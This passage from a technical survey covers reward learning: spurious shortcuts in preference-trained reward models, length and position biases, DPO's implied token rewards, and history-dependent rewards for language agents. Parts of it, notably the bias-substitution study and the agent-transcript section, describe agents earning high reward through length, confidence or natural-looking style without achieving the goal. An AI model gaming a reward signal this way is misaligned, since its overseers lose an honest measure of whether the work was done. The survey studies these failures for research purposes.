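A person could settle the matter by saying "because it inspected both rooms". Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such statements during training. Their model turns a trajectory into a vector φ and the task description into a vector θ, and the reward is the dot product φ·θ. An existing language model turns the reason into a third vector ψ. The method then splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

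φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ.

Suppose one axis represents an object's size, the other represents its colour, and the reason is size. Two trajectories have vectors (3, 2) and (1, −1), and θ is (1, 1), so their full rewards are 5 and 0. Size contributes 3 and 1 to these rewards, leaving remainders of 2 and −1. The method applies the Bradley–Terry loss to 3 and 1, so size must explain the choice. It also penalizes the squared difference between the remainders, here 9, which discourages the model from using colour. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference in reward than the remainder does.

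In the first set of tests, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within a task during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. With camera images and two training tasks, a standard model chose the right trajectory in only 16.7% of colour-swapped comparisons on the picking task, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had clearly learned colour instead of size. With stated reasons, accuracy rose to 70.7%, and to 96.0% with four training tasks.

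When the input was object positions and similar data instead of images, a standard model trained only on the picking task reached 54.0% accuracy on that task, while a model trained with reasons on two tasks reached 82.0%. Accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. On the pulling task, however, a standard model trained on all four tasks did better than the model trained with reasons, with 90.7% against 86.0%.

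Hwang and colleagues also tested misleading background colours. After the colours were swapped, a standard model's accuracy on two pushing tasks was 23.3% and 11.3%, while the looser version of their method reached 79.3% and 90.0%.

A program supplied all the reasons, and in the cube tasks these reasons always named the true cause. Real people may give incomplete reasons or be wrong about why they made a choice. The method also has no memory, because it computes a separate vector for each step and then aggregates them. If it adds the vectors up, it can't express the two-room preference, even when the person states the correct reason. Using reasons to learn such a preference would require a trajectory encoder that remembers earlier steps.

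### Length in language reward models

A reward model for text can score a response using its length, the order of its parts or its ending. Length is the best-measured of these shortcuts. By 2024, researchers had found that reward models often favoured longer responses and that training on these rewards made language models wordier. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers other measurable shortcuts, including the number of paragraphs, the number of exclamation marks and how much of the user's question the response repeats.

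Newer reward models can be biased against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often chose the correct one when it was wordier. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, penalized the wordier version and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it.

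They also found that when a response listed several options, the position of the correct one affected the scores of all five models. The oldest model strongly favoured the last option. Like the two-room shortcuts based on event order or the final frame, this bias depends on where something occurs in the sequence.

Fein and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting the network's average internal activity for concise answers from its average for wordy ones, then removing the resulting direction from its final representation. In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. The correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models selected the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem.

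Removing one shortcut can lead the agent to use another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a language model with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Short answers leave less room for expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confident wording higher.

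Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new problem, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their proof, the reward model and test data stay the same, but the correction works with one starting language model and creates a new problem with another. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a new problem. For the two-room robot, checking for new problems would mean training it on the corrected reward and measuring its final position, episode length and visiting order, as well as whether it inspects both rooms.

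### Training on causes instead of correlations

Some methods try to remove shortcuts without being given a list of them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold and requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

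On mathematics data unlike the training set, the new method chose the better solution 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. A language model trained with the new method's reward then answered 89.6% of such problems correctly, compared with 83.1% for one trained with the standard reward. The new method's average reward also varied little with response length.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. The standard model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on test data from the same source, and the new method lost 1.7. But the correlation was imperfect, since only the rejected response had the phrase in about 4% of pairs, and both or neither had it in 32%. If the phrase had matched the preferences perfectly, the method could not have determined from the comparisons alone which feature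 caused the preferences.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create new comparisons to train the reward model. A language model names qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. It also learns to score two responses equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither answers it. Scoring the longer response higher in these pairs increases the loss.

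This raised one 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added artificial comparisons reached 82.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 32 responses. An automated judge preferred the new method's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's choice in 21.9%, with the rest tied.

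The rewriting isn't perfectly controlled, because making an answer more accurate may also make it longer. For a robot, someone would need a simulator to produce a trajectory that still covers both rooms but ends away from the door. The unrelated-question method would work only if the reward model took the task as an input.

### What each remedy requires

The methods differ mainly in who supplies the information that the original comparisons lack.

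| Remedy | What someone must supply | When it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Varied data | Trajectories in which the shortcut and the true cause come apart | The data vary some shortcuts but not others |
| Active queries | Several candidate rewards, and trajectories on which they disagree | The right reward is not among the candidates |
| Stated reasons | Explanations, and a model that can represent them | The reason is wrong or incomplete |
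| Counterfactual pairs | A way to change one feature at a time | The change affects other features too |
| Restricted models | A list of facts the model may use | The list includes the shortcut or omits the cause |

Varied data may be the easiest option for a robot. Randomizing where it finishes would remove the correlation with the door, even if nobody had noticed that correlation. The new trajectories don't always need judgments. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, a 2025 paper, a model had to find the odd item out in lists such as four fruits and one vegetable. When trained only on fruit lists, it learned to choose whatever was not a fruit, which was often no better than guessing on other categories. When unlabelled lists from the other categories were added, it learned the correct rule.

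If the door is already a suspected spurious feature, the learner can have the person compare a trajectory that inspects both rooms and ends away from the door with one that inspects a single room and ends at the door. One answer is enough if the person never makes mistakes. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model and values inspecting both rooms 1 point more, getting from even odds to 95% confidence takes about six answers on average.

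Restricting the model to a small automaton doesn't reliably prevent it from learning spurious features. An automaton that reads only "in room A" and "in room B" can't learn the door shortcut. But if "near the door" is also an event label, an automaton needs only two states to record whether the robot finished there, and four to check that it visited both rooms. A learner that looks for the smallest automaton would therefore learn the shortcut.

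## Are language-model reward models history-dependent?

The reward models used to train chatbots process a whole response before scoring it, so earlier text can affect the score. Whether this makes the reward history-dependent depends on what counts as the state. If the state is all the text so far, which is the usual choice, the reward depends only on the current state. The reward is history-dependent when the model receives only part of the record, or when something that matters never appears in the text.

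### One score for a whole response

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design of a reward model built from a trained language model. The language model computes a representation (a list of numbers) at each token, and a small added layer converts the last token's representation into a single score for the prompt and response together. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

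Since both responses in a comparison share a prompt, adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt would not change any prediction. If a poem scores 4 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 2, it therefore doesn't mean people would prefer the poem.

This design closely resembles the return-only LSTM of Early and colleagues, which also turns its final output into one number. Neither is trained to score partial sequences, so the score of half a response could be almost anything. An outcome reward model addresses this by predicting at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model instead learns from a separate label for each reasoning step.

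### The text so far as the state

We can treat a whole response as a single action. The language model receives a prompt, chooses a response and gets a score. The episode then has only one step, so there is no history for the reward to depend on.

We can also treat each token as an action. *Hista and Numca* (2026) gives one formal version, in which the state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and adding a token produces the next state. The reward is zero until the response ends, and there is no discounting.

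Suppose a language model must reply with two words, each either A or B, and a person wants both to appear. This is the two-room problem in text, except that the state now records the first choice. The robot was in the same corridor before both trips, but the language model's state after one word is either "prompt, A" or "prompt, B". A reward of 1 for writing B after "prompt, A" or A after "prompt, B", and 0 otherwise, matches the person's preferences. This is a current-state reward, although no sum of fixed scores for the two words would match those preferences.

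This is state augmentation with the entire history as the memory. The language model's policy receives the same text, so it also has a record of the first word. Early and colleagues inferred a hidden state from the judgments and passed it to their agents' policies, but that step is unnecessary here.

But if the state stores everything, almost no state will ever occur twice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. A table with a separate value for each state would be useless for new responses. Reward models can generalize because the underlying language model tends to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

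Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how this happens when training changes only the added layer. After a training step on one comparison, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

h · (h₊ − h₋),

where h is the new response's representation, and h₊ and h₋ are those of the preferred and rejected responses. If h₊ is (2, 1) and h₋ is (1, 1), a new response at (3, 0) gains three times as much as one at (1, 5). A reward machine has an explicit list of which histories count as equivalent. Here, that depends on which texts the language model represents similarly.

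### Dividing the score among tokens

As with the two-room rewards, comparisons of complete responses don't determine how much each token contributed. This matters if someone uses the scores of unfinished responses to guide text generation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximize the score minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the language model before this training. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy π then gives each response y a probability proportional to

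π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. We can therefore put the log-ratio directly into the Bradley–Terry formula and train π on the comparisons.

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what these terms mean. If π is optimal, the term for each token is

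β ln(π(token)/π_ref(token)) = r + V(after) − V(before),

where r is the token's reward and V is the value of the text so far. This value is the expected future reward under the best policy, minus the future penalties. The equation is a case of reshaping, with V as the potential.

In the two-word example, suppose the reference model picks A or B with equal probability and β is 1. After the first word, V is ln((e¹ + e⁰)/2), or 0.62, because one continuation earns 1 and the other earns 0. V is also 0.62 at the start, since both first words are equally promising. DPO's implied rewards are then as follows:

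| Response | Person's value | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AB or BA | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AA or BB | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The totals differ by 1, as the person's values do. If the person instead valued only AB, DPO would give 0.26 to the first A and 0.38 to the B after it, so the A would get some of the credit for the final result it made possible.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token reward has an equivalent of this form that gives the same preferences and the same best policy. DPO may still not recover the person's own token rewards. In the two-room example, one reward gave credit only for completing both visits, and another gave part of the credit in advance. Both would produce the table above. DPO uses each token's advantage as its share of the score, without evidence that people divide the score the same way.

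A negative value doesn't mean that the person disliked a token either, because the implied reward, averaged over text from the reference model, is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In the table, that average is −0.12.

### When the derivation fails

The proof requires both responses to start from the same prompt and reach a proper end. If a length limit cuts off a response, the value of the unfinished text does not drop to zero, and the sum of DPO's implied rewards includes it. A promising fragment therefore gets credit for the reward its continuation might have earned.

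The derivation also assumes that the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. In a conversation, the other person's reply is added too, and the language model doesn't control it. Suppose a support agent asks a customer for an order number. Half of the customers supply it, which leads to an outcome worth 2, and the other half leave, which is worth 0. If the agent writes the same words in both conversations, DPO gives them equal scores and predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model would choose the successful conversation 88% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues suggest using DPO on whole agent transcripts, but their proof doesn't cover tools with unpredictable results.

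Finally, the formula describes an optimal policy, but real training has limited data. Razin and colleagues tested how well DPO's implied reward carries over to new wording. They trained models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then paraphrased the responses. A standard reward model ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implied reward ranked all the original pairs correctly, but only about 2% of the paraphrased ones.

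The difference comes from how the implied reward generalizes. This reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, so raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning. In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, standard reward models usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics. An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that the implied reward consistently did worse than a standard reward model.

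The evidence that DPO identifies the right tokens is mostly anecdotal. Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer by changing the salary and the seniority of the position. The implied rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. They describe this as an early qualitative sign.

They also tested a search that uses the token probabilities to keep several promising partial summaries at once. Keeping five instead of one raised the summaries' win rate against the human-preferred ones by 10 to 15 percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The token values were therefore useful for a limited search, but a more thorough search found summaries that they overrated.

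### Do models use the order of the text?

A reward model that receives the whole text doesn't necessarily use the order of events, but Razin and colleagues' experiment with graphs shows that it can learn to when the task requires it. Each prompt described a network of points, and both responses listed every point once. Only the preferred response listed them in an order that formed a closed route along existing connections, so a model that ignored order could only guess. On new graphs, a standard reward model chose correctly 98.0% of the time and DPO's implied reward 99.3%. The language model trained with DPO wrote no correct routes itself.

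Models trained on ordinary judgments may learn less about the order of steps. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models by altering mathematical problems and their solutions. Removing the question had little effect on the scores, but removing reasoning steps changed them considerably. The models therefore relied on whether the solution looked complete rather than whether each step followed from the one before.

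Language models can also find an answer without using the order of the reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of worked solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems, then asked three models to extract the final answers. This made almost no difference to accuracy. A reward model that mainly looks for a correct answer could be similarly insensitive to order, though this experiment didn't test reward models.

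*CRoS* (2026) uses shuffling to create a reward. It splits a model's reasoning into lines, shuffles them several times, and measures the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the original answer after each shuffled version. The reward compares these probabilities with the probability after the original order. Shuffling may change an answer's probability without changing which answer is most likely, so the reward could detect order effects that accuracy misses. But it measures whether order affects the frozen model's predictions, and a person's judgment may not depend on order in the same way.

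The evidence for conversations is less clear. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested models that were answering questions rather than scoring conversations. When the turns of artificial dialogues were reordered, two models changed their answers in 8.5% to 18.5% of cases. On other dialogues, where a language model judged whether the content of the answers had changed, the rate was between 50% and 85%, depending on the models used. The paper reports these results in an appendix because the scoring methods were too different to compare.

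Sensitivity to order isn't necessarily good, since Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option in a list can affect a reward model's score even when it shouldn't. A good test would ask people to compare a text with a reordered copy, then check whether the reward model's scores match their judgments. For instance, the score should change when a conclusion comes before its evidence, but not when someone swaps two items on a shopping list.

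### When the text is not the whole state

Long transcripts may not fit in a language model's input, so developers shorten or summarize them. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a tool-using agent's state contains the record of its earlier tool calls, which may be summarized. If the summary leaves out something the evaluator cares about, the two-room problem occurs again.

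Suppose an agent may send a contract only after a lawyer approves it. The lawyer approves in one transcript and refuses in another, but both transcripts are summarized as "contacted the lawyer". A reward based on the summary must give sending the contract the same score in both cases. A reward model given the full transcript could score them differently, but an agent given only the summary still couldn't tell whether to send the contract. Like the added variables of Bacchus and colleagues, the summary has to contain enough information to determine the current reward and to update the summary later.

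Even a complete transcript records only what the agent observed. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines a software agent's state as the prompt and all tool calls and outputs so far, and uses a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. Two runs with identical transcripts can still leave the computer in different conditions if, say, another user changed a file during one of them. A person inspecting the files would judge the two outcomes differently, but a reward model given only the transcripts could at best predict the average judgment.

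A similar problem can arise with human readers. In the model of Kausik and colleagues, the average effect of a reader's internal state depends only on the text so far. But if the reader's reaction also depends on yesterday's conversation with the same chatbot, the current text isn't enough to predict it.

A language model may also fail to infer a relevant fact from information in the text. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this with tasks controlled by a hidden finite-state machine. An agent received the events as written tool outputs and had to infer the machine's state. In one task, which required counting modulo 5, acting at random would earn a reward of 0.20 and the best possible policy would earn 0.55. The agent's reward showed no upward trend over 300 rounds of reinforcement learning with any of three random seeds.

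After training, the machine's state was about as easy to read from the network's internal activity as before. Training the network directly to predict the state worked better, but only partly. These preliminary tests used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and a simple learning algorithm. They suggest that putting the history in the state doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to use it. A count that a reward machine stores in a few states may be hard for a language model to learn from rewards alone.

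### Comparing whole conversations

In most early training from human feedback, people compared single replies. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that people often can't judge a reply without seeing what happens next. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may seem less helpful than one that answers immediately, but the question may lead to a much better answer.

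The method compares complete conversations. The state before each reply contains the whole dialogue, so the preference depends only on the two final states. The clarifying question is hard to judge because its benefit comes later, so the learner has to plan ahead. Adding memory wouldn't help, because the state already includes the past.

They tested the method with a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a student. Students differed in how they liked to learn, and the teacher had to find out what each one preferred. The strongest version of their algorithm (MTPO-τ) and a multi-turn version of standard reward-based training learned from comparisons of whole conversations, while a single-turn method learned from comparisons of individual replies. Google's language model Gemini Ultra judged the results, and the table shows how often each multi-turn method beat the single-turn one.

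| Method | 770-million-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-turn with a reward model | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ | 72.3% | 95.1% |

Another single-turn method continued the conversation after each of two possible replies and compared the endings. This accounts for later effects, but the method still lost to MTPO-τ 63% of the time in a separate evaluation with a smaller language model as the judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that these comparisons become outdated as the policy changes, because the new policy would continue the conversation differently.

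MTPO-τ also doesn't assume that each conversation has a score. Suppose someone prefers a lecture to a quiz, a quiz to a discussion, and a discussion to a lecture. No reward can produce this cycle, however much history it uses, because the lecture would have to score higher than itself. The algorithm searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, if every preference is equally strong, it would choose among the three formats at random.

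In a second test, where a car dealer tried to get a high price, the true reward was a number. The simpler version of the algorithm, MTPO, earned 58.6 when it learned from a fixed set of comparisons, about the same as the 58.4 earned by an agent that received the reward directly. An agent trained with a learned reward model earned 53.2. Both tests used simulated people, and in the teaching task Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so the results don't show how well the methods would satisfy human users.

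The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how other researchers adapted DPO to several turns. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to complete tool-use transcripts, favouring those with better tool use and more accurate answers, but notes that one comparison per transcript gives only coarse guidance.

### Reward models for agent transcripts

Reading a complete agent transcript takes a long time, so researchers often use language models to produce the comparisons. In *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025), an agent explores an environment while pursuing a randomly chosen goal. A language model then reads the transcript and writes a goal that the agent did achieve, along with transcripts that fail to achieve that goal. A reward model learns to distinguish the successes from the failures, and the agent uses the reward model's scores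 to choose among several attempts or to search for a good sequence of actions.

This method needs no human labels, but the reward model might learn to tell successes from failures by their style, because the successful transcripts come from real exploration and a language model writes the failures. An agent could then get a high score for behaviour that looks natural but doesn't achieve the goal.

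*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark that tries to limit such shortcuts. A panel of language models selects good transcripts, and the researchers pair them with failures of similar length and format. The tasks test whether a reward model can judge an agent's planning, recovery from errors and handling of unsafe requests. Some of these judgments depend on history. For example, repeating a search may be sensible after an error message but wasteful after a successful result.

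*RankJudge* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which the worse of two conversations contains exactly one flawed reply. The judge must choose the better conversation, identify the flawed reply in the other, and classify the flaw as one of seven types. This shows whether a judge chose correctly for the right reason. However, the judge knows there is only one flaw, which makes the task easier than judging an ordinary conversation. The design also can't test judgments about two replies that are each acceptable alone but contradict each other, unless the benchmark counts the second as the flaw.

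*All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a reward model for agents that retrieve facts from long records. Before training, the model's scores hardly varied with the quality of the evidence an agent used. After training on comparisons of complete transcripts, the scores rose with the share of relevant evidence the agent found and the share of its chosen evidence that was relevant. In one pair, both agents should have had enough evidence, but the lower-scoring one repeated a fact and confused a person's stated preference with an inference about the composer Vivaldi. To detect the repetition, the reward model has to compare a sentence with earlier ones, which it can do because the transcript contains them all.

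A score for a whole transcript still has to guide individual actions. *ProAS* (2026) redistributes credit among them by merging successful transcripts into a graph and using the graph to measure how far each new attempt has progressed.

### Automata and temporal logic for language agents

Some researchers give language agents an explicit memory even though the whole transcript is available. *GLARE* (ICML 2026) converts a transcript into a list of events, translates the events into linear temporal logic formulas and compiles these into automata. Changes in an automaton's state produce rewards while the agent acts, as in a reward machine.

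The automaton can give a reward as soon as the agent makes progress, without a language model rereading and scoring the growing transcript each time.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, *GLARE* raised the success rate by 12.1% compared with a standard method, group relative policy optimization. That method samples several attempts at a task and credits each according to how its final reward compares with the group average. *GLARE* also did 8.1% better than using language models as judges, with 15% of the computation.

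The advantage here comes from earlier and more consistent feedback, since a reward based on the full transcript could express the same preferences. As with reward machines, the method fails if the list of events leaves out something that matters.

*LogicGuard* (2025) uses temporal logic to restrict actions instead of rewarding them. One language model chooses actions while another examines complete transcripts and proposes new rules, such as never entering a room before checking that it is safe. The system blocks actions that would break the rules. The rules can prevent a known mistake without changing the reward, but they can't rank permitted transcripts.
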